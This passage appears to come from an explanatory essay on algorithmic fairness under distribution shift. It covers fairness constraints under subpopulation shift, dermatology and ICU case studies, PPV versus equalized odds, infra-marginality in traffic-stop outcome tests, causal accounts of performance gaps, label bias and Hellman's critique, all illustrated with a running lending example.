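*Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020) analyzes when a fairness constraint helps if group sizes change. It assumes that a given classifier's error rate within each group is the same in source and target, so the gap between groups can't change for a fixed classifier, though the overall error can.

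Suppose an ordinary classifier errs on 10% of a majority group and 30% of a minority, while one constrained to have equal error rates errs on 15% of each. If the minority is 20% of the training data, the ordinary classifier has the lower overall error there, 14% against 15%. If the minority is half of the target data, the ordinary classifier's overall error rises to 20%, while the constrained one's stays at 15%. The two have the same overall error when the minority's share is 25%. Enforcing equal error rates therefore improves overall accuracy only if the minority's share in the target data is far enough above its share in training.

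Requiring equal error rates can fail to help even when the best classifier for the target satisfies the requirement, because other classifiers may satisfy it too and the training data may favour one of those. The paper proves that, with two groups and one error rate for each, the constraint recovers the best target classifier after any change in group sizes, provided that this classifier satisfies the constraint. For equalized odds, another sufficient condition is that the overall share of each label stays the same, though the groups' shares among people with each label may change.

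The paper excludes calibration from its theory because calibration conditions on the model's output. PPV does too, so the mathematics behind the proofs doesn't hold for it. Suppose one classifier approves 10 people, of whom 9 repay, and another approves 90, of whom 45 repay. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an error rate halfway between theirs. But the PPV is 54% (27 expected repayers out of 50 expected approvals), while the average of the two classifiers' PPVs is 70%.

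*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023) made a training set of real dermatology images increasingly lopsided by sex, skin tone or age, and always tested on the same three datasets. One test set came from the same source as the training images, which isolates the effect of the lopsided training set. The other two came from elsewhere, so their results also reflect other differences between sites. The remedy is to train the classifier partly on synthetic images from a generative model, which is itself trained on labelled training images and unlabelled images from all three sources. The method therefore requires images from the target site, but not diagnoses.

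### New countries and new wards

Natural shifts rarely change just one aspect of the data. The moves between US states in Chen and colleagues' census test may come closest to a pure covariate shift. Schrouff and colleagues trained their dermatology model on 12,024 adult cases from 17 American sites. It uses photographs, age and sex to classify each case as one of 26 common skin conditions or "other". A prediction counts as correct if the true condition is among the model's top three. The figures below are averages over ten training runs.

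| Accuracy | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| Ages 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Ages 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| Ages 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest age gap (points) | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| Gap between sexes (points) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

The Colombian data also include 544 children, for whom the model was 85.3% accurate. Counting them widens the age gap from 12.9 to 16.3 points. The American data have no children, so the 12.9-point gap is the fairer comparison.

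The gap between the sexes hardly moved, but the age gap grew more than tenfold, so an auditor who checked only sex would have missed the change. In Australia and New Zealand, adults under 30 lost 1 point of accuracy, while people over 65 lost nearly 22.

Schrouff and colleagues tested each part of the data separately for changes, after reweighting the cases to match on the variables that cause that part. Patients in both new places were older, with a median age of 44 in Colombia and 58 in Australia and New Zealand, compared with 40 in the United States. Among people of the same age and sex, 3 of the 27 condition categories differed in frequency in Colombia and 25 in Australia and New Zealand, where the cases came from skin cancer clinics. The photographs also differed among people with the same condition, age and sex.

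So this wasn't a covariate shift in the sense of a fixed P(Y|X). The same picture of a mole is more likely to be a melanoma at a skin cancer clinic than at a general service, because melanomas are more common there. Clinicians had also confirmed some of the Australian and New Zealand diagnoses by biopsy, so the labels themselves may have differed. (Schrouff and colleagues do find a "covariate shift", but they use the term for a change in the images given their causes, such as the disease.)

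The different mix of conditions in older patients can't explain the whole gap either. For one benign growth common in older people, accuracy differed by 4 points between age groups in the United States and by 32 in Australia and New Zealand, where accuracy rose with age. For ordinary moles, accuracy fell with age, and the gap grew from 24 to 39 points. A model that relies heavily on the patient's age would produce this pattern, though some of these age groups had few cases.

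More varied training data didn't solve the problem. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian and New Zealand cases to the training set and tested the new model in Colombia. On the stricter measure, which counts only the model's first choice, the age gap there was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 before.

Their other test used MIMIC-III to predict which patients would stay in intensive care for more than three days. The source was 17,641 patients in general, surgical and trauma units, and the target was 10,442 in cardiac units. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, and the age gap stayed at about 7 points. But accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% to 83.2% while it hardly changed for those over 65, so the groups' positions changed. The gap between the sexes grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

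Here the chance of a long stay may have been the same for similar patients in both sets. Schrouff and colleagues found no significant difference after accounting for age, sex, earlier illnesses and treatments. But the test was weak, because the two sets differed so much that a model could tell them apart 87% of the time. The data also lacked the reason for admission, which probably affects everything else.

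The researchers then corrected the model on the source data so that it satisfied equalized odds across age groups. The correction worked there, and even cut the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units it did harm:

| Gap between age groups in cardiac units (points) | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 5 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 7 | 11.4 |

A similar correction for demographic parity left that gap slightly larger in the cardiac units (7.8 points instead of 6.6), though the difference is within the variation between runs. A hospital that tested the corrected model only in its general wards would have thought the problem was solved.

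### From equalized odds to PPV

Rezaei and colleagues measured true positive rates, Havaldar and colleagues measured equalized odds and accuracy, and Singh and colleagues measured equalized odds and demographic parity. Schrouff and colleagues measured equalized odds, accuracy and demographic parity. None of the four studies measured PPV by group. Singh and colleagues came closest with a precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against the true positive rate, but they drew it for all patients together. Asiaee and Aryan tracked a PPV gap, but in simulations of label shift.

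The earlier formula for PPV, rewritten as odds, links these metrics:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]

where π is the group's base rate. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds in the target, the last factor is the same for both groups, and any PPV gap comes from their base rates. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, a group with a base rate of 50% has a PPV of 89%, and one with a base rate of 30% has a PPV of 77%. A method that restores equalized odds perfectly after a shift could therefore leave a gap of 12 points.

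A small violation of equalized odds can also occur alongside a large PPV gap when label 1 is rare. Suppose 10% of people in each group have a disease and a test detects 80% of the cases in both groups. If it wrongly flags 2% of the healthy people in one group and 5% in the other, the equalized odds gap is only 3 percentage points, but the PPVs are 82% and 64%.

False positive rates can also differ between groups when PPV does not. In the lender's city with a 30/35/35 mix of records, the gap in false positive rates was 18 points while PPV was 75% in both groups. Rezaei and colleagues compared only true positive rates, which on their own are even less informative about PPV, because PPV depends just as much on false positives.

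Accuracy and PPV can move in opposite directions. If a model finds 70% of melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of other cases, its PPV is 12% where 1 case in 100 is a melanoma and 61% where 1 in 10 is. The dermatology model's accuracy fell at the skin cancer clinics, but its PPV for melanoma could have risen there.

Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work. The experiments that impose a shift hide the target labels only from the training methods, so researchers can still use those labels to count how many positive predictions came true in each group. To isolate the effect of covariate shift, they would also have to keep one classifier fixed while changing the mix of people, instead of training a new one for each shift.

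## Does a gap caused by different inputs mean the classifier is unfair?

A gap caused by different inputs doesn't by itself mean the classifier is unfair, and equal PPVs wouldn't show that it is fair. In the lender's new city, group A's PPV is 75% and group B's is 66%, yet an applicant from A and one from B with the same credit record are equally likely to repay and get the same score and the same decision. The covariate shift here is between groups in one population, and the dispute is over whether the resulting gap wrongs anybody.

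### One cutoff, two success rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed detecting discrimination from the outcomes of decisions. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. This outcome test compares PPVs. In the new city it indicates discrimination against group A, whose approved members repay more often. A campaigner worried about bad loans would probably have said that group B was the one being harmed.

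Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show how an outcome test can wrongly suggest discrimination. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police officers can tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply the same standard to both groups, but they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers.

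Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision maker who treats two groups alike uses the same cutoff, or margin, for both. PPV averages over everyone past the margin, so it depends on how far past it each group's members lie.

The same statistics can even fit discrimination against either group. Simoiu and colleagues construct two hypothetical worlds in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of the searches of blue drivers. The cutoff for red drivers is 30% in both worlds. The cutoff for blue drivers is 35% in one, which discriminates against red drivers, and 25% in the other, which discriminates against blue drivers.

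Corbett-Davies and Goel argue from payoffs that PPV, like every other confusion-matrix metric, is a poor measure of fairness. Suppose the lender gains $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $100 on a default. Lending to someone whose chance of repaying is r earns 100r − 100(1 − r) on average, which is positive when r is above 0.5, the lender's cutoff. Thin-record applicants in either group have a 60% chance of repaying, so a loan to one earns $20 on average. Restoring parity by turning away three-quarters of group B's thin-record applicants would cost the lender $6,000 for every 1,000 group B applicants.

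In their view, a gap in these metrics reflects the shapes of the groups' risk distributions more than the quality of the decisions. A group may have a low PPV because it faces a lower cutoff, or only because fewer of its members have label 1.

A 2023 revision by Corbett-Davies, Goel and three colleagues gives a medical example. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they will screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. To screen 75% of each group, they would need to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients at relatively high risk would then miss a useful test, and some white patients at low risk would get an unnecessary one. The revision also proves that for almost every set of group risk distributions, the best policy violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates.

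Making predictions worse can also equalize error rates. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel grouped low-risk and high-risk black defendants together and gave everyone in the group its average score. The false positive rate for black defendants fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than guessing.

### Four and a half million traffic stops

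Simoiu and colleagues looked for infra-marginality in 4.5 million stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014. Here a positive prediction is an officer's decision to search and label 1 is contraband, so the PPV is the share of searches that find contraband. The last column is their estimate of the chance of contraband above which officers search.

| Driver | Stops that led to a search | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cutoff |
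|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Police records don't directly show the cutoff. For each race in each department, we know the search rate and the success rate, but not the cutoff or the average and spread of the chance of contraband. With four races and 100 departments, that makes 800 known figures and 1,200 unknown ones. Simoiu and colleagues reduced the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the average and the spread each combine an effect of race with an effect of the department.

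Search success rates for white and black drivers differ by only 3 points, but the estimated cutoff for black drivers is less than half the cutoff for white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test wrongly suggested bias against white drivers, because officers found contraband in 16% of their searches of black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers. The estimated cutoffs were 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against black drivers. More of the black drivers were easy to identify as carrying something, perhaps because the contraband was in plain view, and this raised the average success rate for searches of black drivers.

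So infra-marginality hid discrimination in North Carolina. This shows only that a PPV gap is weak evidence for or against unfairness, so a gap elsewhere could still come from an unfair classifier.

Gaebler and Goel (2024) warn in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that estimated cutoffs like these are also sensitive to the assumed shape of the risk distributions. (Goel worked on both papers.) They propose inferring discrimination only when two signs agree, which for loans means that the group has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate. They prove that the inference is correct if one group's share of the people at each risk level steadily rises or falls as risk increases. This was roughly true in their data on lending, law school, bail and policing.

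They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, looking for groups that police searched more often but less successfully. They found evidence of discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. The outcome test alone would have suggested that police in about a third of the agencies set a lower bar for searching white people than black people.

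In the new city the lender approves half of each group, so the two signs don't agree and the test finds no discrimination. But the condition behind the proof fails there. With equal numbers of applicants from each group, group B's share rises from 50% of those with recent defaults to 62% of those with thin records, then falls to 29% of those with long ones. If 55% of group A had recent defaults, 18% thin records and 27% long ones, the lender would approve 45% of them and their PPV would be 78%. The test would wrongly report discrimination against group A.

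### Checking the people near the cutoff

An auditor who has the scores can compare the outcomes of people who only just qualified, as Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) do in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*. In one of their examples, an employer hires everyone whose qualification is at least 0.6. The hires from one group succeed 75% of the time and those from the other 78%, but the least qualified hires succeed 60% of the time in both groups.

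The lender passes this check because its least creditworthy approved applicants, those with thin records, repay 60% of the time in each group. It would fail if it gave thin and long records the same score of 0.75, because everyone it approved would then be at the margin and the check would show the full 9-point gap. That seems right, since the lender would be ignoring information that helps predict repayment. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that ignores such information on purpose. It scores applicants only by zip code so that it can refuse creditworthy black applicants in poor neighborhoods, yet its scores are perfectly calibrated if black and white residents of each zip code default equally often.

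Yu and Saint-Jacques used the method on an old version of a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about new jobs. Among people with similar scores, including those just above the cutoff, men had better outcomes than women, so men effectively faced a higher bar. Sending the same number of notifications to the members with the best corrected scores would have raised the total outcome by almost 1%.

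### Which differences between groups produce a gap

Pfohl and colleagues begin with six causal graphs showing possible reasons why groups differ. In three of them the inputs cause the label, as habits cause disease, and in the other three the label causes the inputs, as disease causes symptoms. Group membership is not a cause in any of them. A two-headed arrow stands for an unrecorded factor that differs between groups and affects the inputs or the label.

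The table shows the graphs and what an auditor must hold equal between the groups to eliminate the performance gap in a model that doesn't use group membership.

| Graph | What differs between groups | What stays the same | What to hold equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Mix of inputs | Chance of label 1 at each input | Inputs |
| Outcome shift | Chance of label 1 at each input | Mix of inputs | Neither inputs nor labels suffice |
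| Label shift | Share with each label | Mix of inputs within each label | Labels |
| Presentation shift | Mix of inputs within each label | Share with each label | Neither inputs nor labels suffice |
| Complex shift (two graphs) | Both of the things that differ in the simpler graphs | Neither | Neither inputs nor labels suffice |

Equal performance on every metric is guaranteed only if the joint distribution of scores and labels is the same in each group. Even the best possible predictions don't guarantee this in any of the six graphs. Under covariate shift, this is because the groups' inputs differ, as in the lender example. A particular metric can still be equal by chance, as PPV was in the lender's source population.

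Covariate shift is also the only one of the six graphs in which knowing a person's group doesn't improve the best model's predictions. In the others, people with the same inputs have different risks in different groups, so a model that ignores group gets some people's risk wrong. If the model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible, differences between groups in the mix of scores explain the whole gap in all six graphs.

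### Comparing groups with the same inputs

Pfohl and colleagues turn this into a measurement. For each group g they take the entire population, give each person a weight proportional to the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to g, and recompute the metric. This is importance weighting with a group in place of a target city. Then

T_g = performance in group g − performance in the whole population, weighted to match group g

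Say the new city has 1,000 applicants from each group. Of the 650 people with thin records, 400 are from group B, so each person gets a weight of 400/650. Of the 350 with long records, 100 are from group B, so each gets a weight of 100/350. The weighted population has 400 thin records, of which 240 are good loans, and 100 long records, of which 90 are good loans. Its PPV is 66%, the same as group B's, so T is zero and the difference in credit records explains the whole gap.

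Now suppose group B's thin-record borrowers repaid only 42% of the time. Group B's PPV would be 51.6% and the weighted population's would be 57.1%, so T would be −5.5 points. This greatly understates the unexplained gap, because the population includes group B itself, which pulls the benchmark down. Weighting group A alone to match group B gives 66%, which is 14.4 points above group B's PPV. T is a good test of whether inputs explain the gap, but for a large group it is a poor measure of how much they leave unexplained.

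Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data from each graph. For models that ignored group membership, matching on inputs removed the differences in average loss only under covariate shift or when the groups' inputs barely overlapped. PPV followed the same pattern. Matching on labels worked only under label shift, and only for models that ignored group membership. Including group membership as an input generally improved predictions outside covariate shift, though this often meant a higher true positive rate with more false positives, or a lower rate with fewer.

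Little overlap between the groups' inputs can mislead an auditor. If only members of group B have foreign credit records, the weighted population at that input consists entirely of group B, so the comparison shows no difference whatever their repayment rate. Any gap that comes from these people will look harmless.

They then used census survey data to compare racial and ethnic groups on two tasks. For predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, group membership added little, and differences in inputs explained much of the gap in performance. For predicting whether someone has public health insurance, group membership improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in inputs generally did not explain the gaps. The results differed even though both tasks use the same survey, so an auditor can't assume that what holds for one label holds for another. Because nobody knows the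 true causal graph for either task, the results are best read as tests of whether people from different groups with the same recorded inputs have the same chance of the label, which they usually did not for insurance.

### When a poor fit looks like a hard mix

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that, under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership passes their comparison when the auditor matches on inputs, however bad the model is. Such a model makes the same mistakes about the same kinds of people in both groups, so it does worse on the group with more of those people, and the auditor attributes the gap to the inputs.

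For example, suppose the lender's forms record whether applicants pay their household bills on time. Half of the thin-record applicants in each group do, and 80% of them repay their loans. The other half don't, and 40% of them repay. The lender had few thin-record loans to learn from, so its model missed this and scored them all at 0.60. A model that had learned it would refuse the second half:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | T |
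|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of the current model | 75% | 66% | 9 points | 0 |
| PPV of the better model | 86.7% | 83.3% | 3.3 points | 0 |

More than half of the gap came from a poor fit, but the comparison gives T = 0 for both models. Matching on scores can also miss a poor fit, since a poor model's scores can mean the same thing in every group. An auditor has to look for the better model, by fitting one to each group separately or by testing calibration within narrower categories of applicants. Neither method can find a pattern if there are too few loans to show it.

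### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far takes the recorded labels as true. Corbett-Davies and Goel call bias in labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Suppose a tool flags 100 defendants in each of two groups, and 60 in each go on to commit a crime. If police arrest 90% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded PPVs will be 54% and 36%. This 18-point gap comes entirely from the difference in arrest rates. Such a difference could also hide a real gap.

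The size of this problem varies with the label. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that race distorts arrests for violent crime much less than arrests for drug offenses. A missed loan payment is the event the lender cares about. The LinkedIn audit is more vulnerable to the problem because its measure of a good outcome includes attention from recruiters. If recruiters prefer men, male applicants will look better qualified than they are. Yu and Saint-Jacques count that as human bias, separate from the algorithm's, but an algorithm corrected to fit those outcomes would reproduce the preference.

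Which people enter the data also matters. Pfohl and colleagues find that the best model for each group still works in the wider population if entry depends only on recorded inputs or on the group. If entry depends on the outcome, the scores will be miscalibrated, but equally so in every group. If it depends on both the outcome and the group, the same score may mean different things in different groups. This could happen if a lender's staff meet thin-record applicants in person and are better at spotting the reliable ones in group A. Pfohl and colleagues say their conclusions apply mainly where the data are unbiased and representative, and where accurate prediction serves everybody's interests.

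### Whether people are owed equal reliability

On another view, a prediction should be equally reliable for every group, whatever causes a gap between them. Northpointe defended COMPAS on this ground. Someone who holds this view could object that 34% of the lender's approved borrowers in group B default, compared with 25% in group A, and that borrowers who default owe fees and lose future credit.

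Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, rejects equal predictive value as a standard of fair treatment. She argues that it bears on what we should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how we should act. An investor who bought the lender's loans and knew only each borrower's group would be right to expect more defaults from group B. If the lender also shared the scores, the investor would expect the same risk of default from any two borrowers with a score of 0.60. Sharing the scores would change what the investor believes and remove the unequal reliability, without taking a loan away from anyone.

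Defaults still harm the borrowers, and that is a reason to question the cutoff. If the full cost of a default, including the cost to the borrower, were three times the benefit of a repaid loan, a loan would be worthwhile only if the chance of repayment were above 75%. Thin-record loans would then be a mistake in both groups, and the lender should stop making them.

Hellman prefers to compare groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. She takes an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm compounds an earlier injustice, though she doesn't think the inequality is unfair in itself. For every 1,000 applicants in the new city, the lender makes 125 bad loans to group A and refuses 100 of its members who would have repaid, a ratio of 1.25. For group B the figures are 170 and 100, a ratio of 1.7.

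An accurate lender therefore sets off her alarm too, and the next question is why group B's records are thin. In the example, many of its members arrived in the country recently. If their records were thin because banks had refused to serve them for years, the scores would be just as accurate, but the lender would be passing on the effects of that refusal. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in risk can come from past discrimination. They think it misleading to call an algorithm unfair for accurately detecting those differences, but they allow that a society might set different lending standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

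### What an auditor would do about the nine points

An auditor who followed Corbett-Davies and Goel would ask whether the lender holds everyone to the same standard. The auditor would check that thin-record borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups, that the lender hasn't left out useful information, and that 50% is a sensible cutoff given the costs. With 250 thin-record loans in group A and 400 in group B, the estimated difference in repayment rates would be uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the auditor would need more loans to rule out a moderate double standard. If the lender passed these checks, the auditor would leave the rule unchanged.

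Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting the plain gap, the weighted comparison, and the causal assumptions behind the choice of what to match on. Because of the blind spot, the auditor should also refit the model before accepting that credit records explain the gap. Under Hellman's approach, the auditor would also investigate the history behind those records.

Equalizing PPV would require the lender to change its decisions. Refusing most of group B's thin-record applicants while approving group A's would treat people with identical records differently. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 for everyone would avoid that but would halve group A's approvals and cut group B's by four-fifths.

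Better information is the one remedy they could all accept. Hellman considers improving accuracy the most promising way to make algorithms fairer, and thinks the law leaves more room than many assume for using race or sex to do it. Corbett-Davies and Goel also want the most accurate risk estimates available. In the household-bills example, the better model raised both groups' PPV and cut the gap to 3.3 points. But with that model the lender also refused 200 of every 1,000 group B applicants it had been approving, and 80 of those 200 would have repaid.
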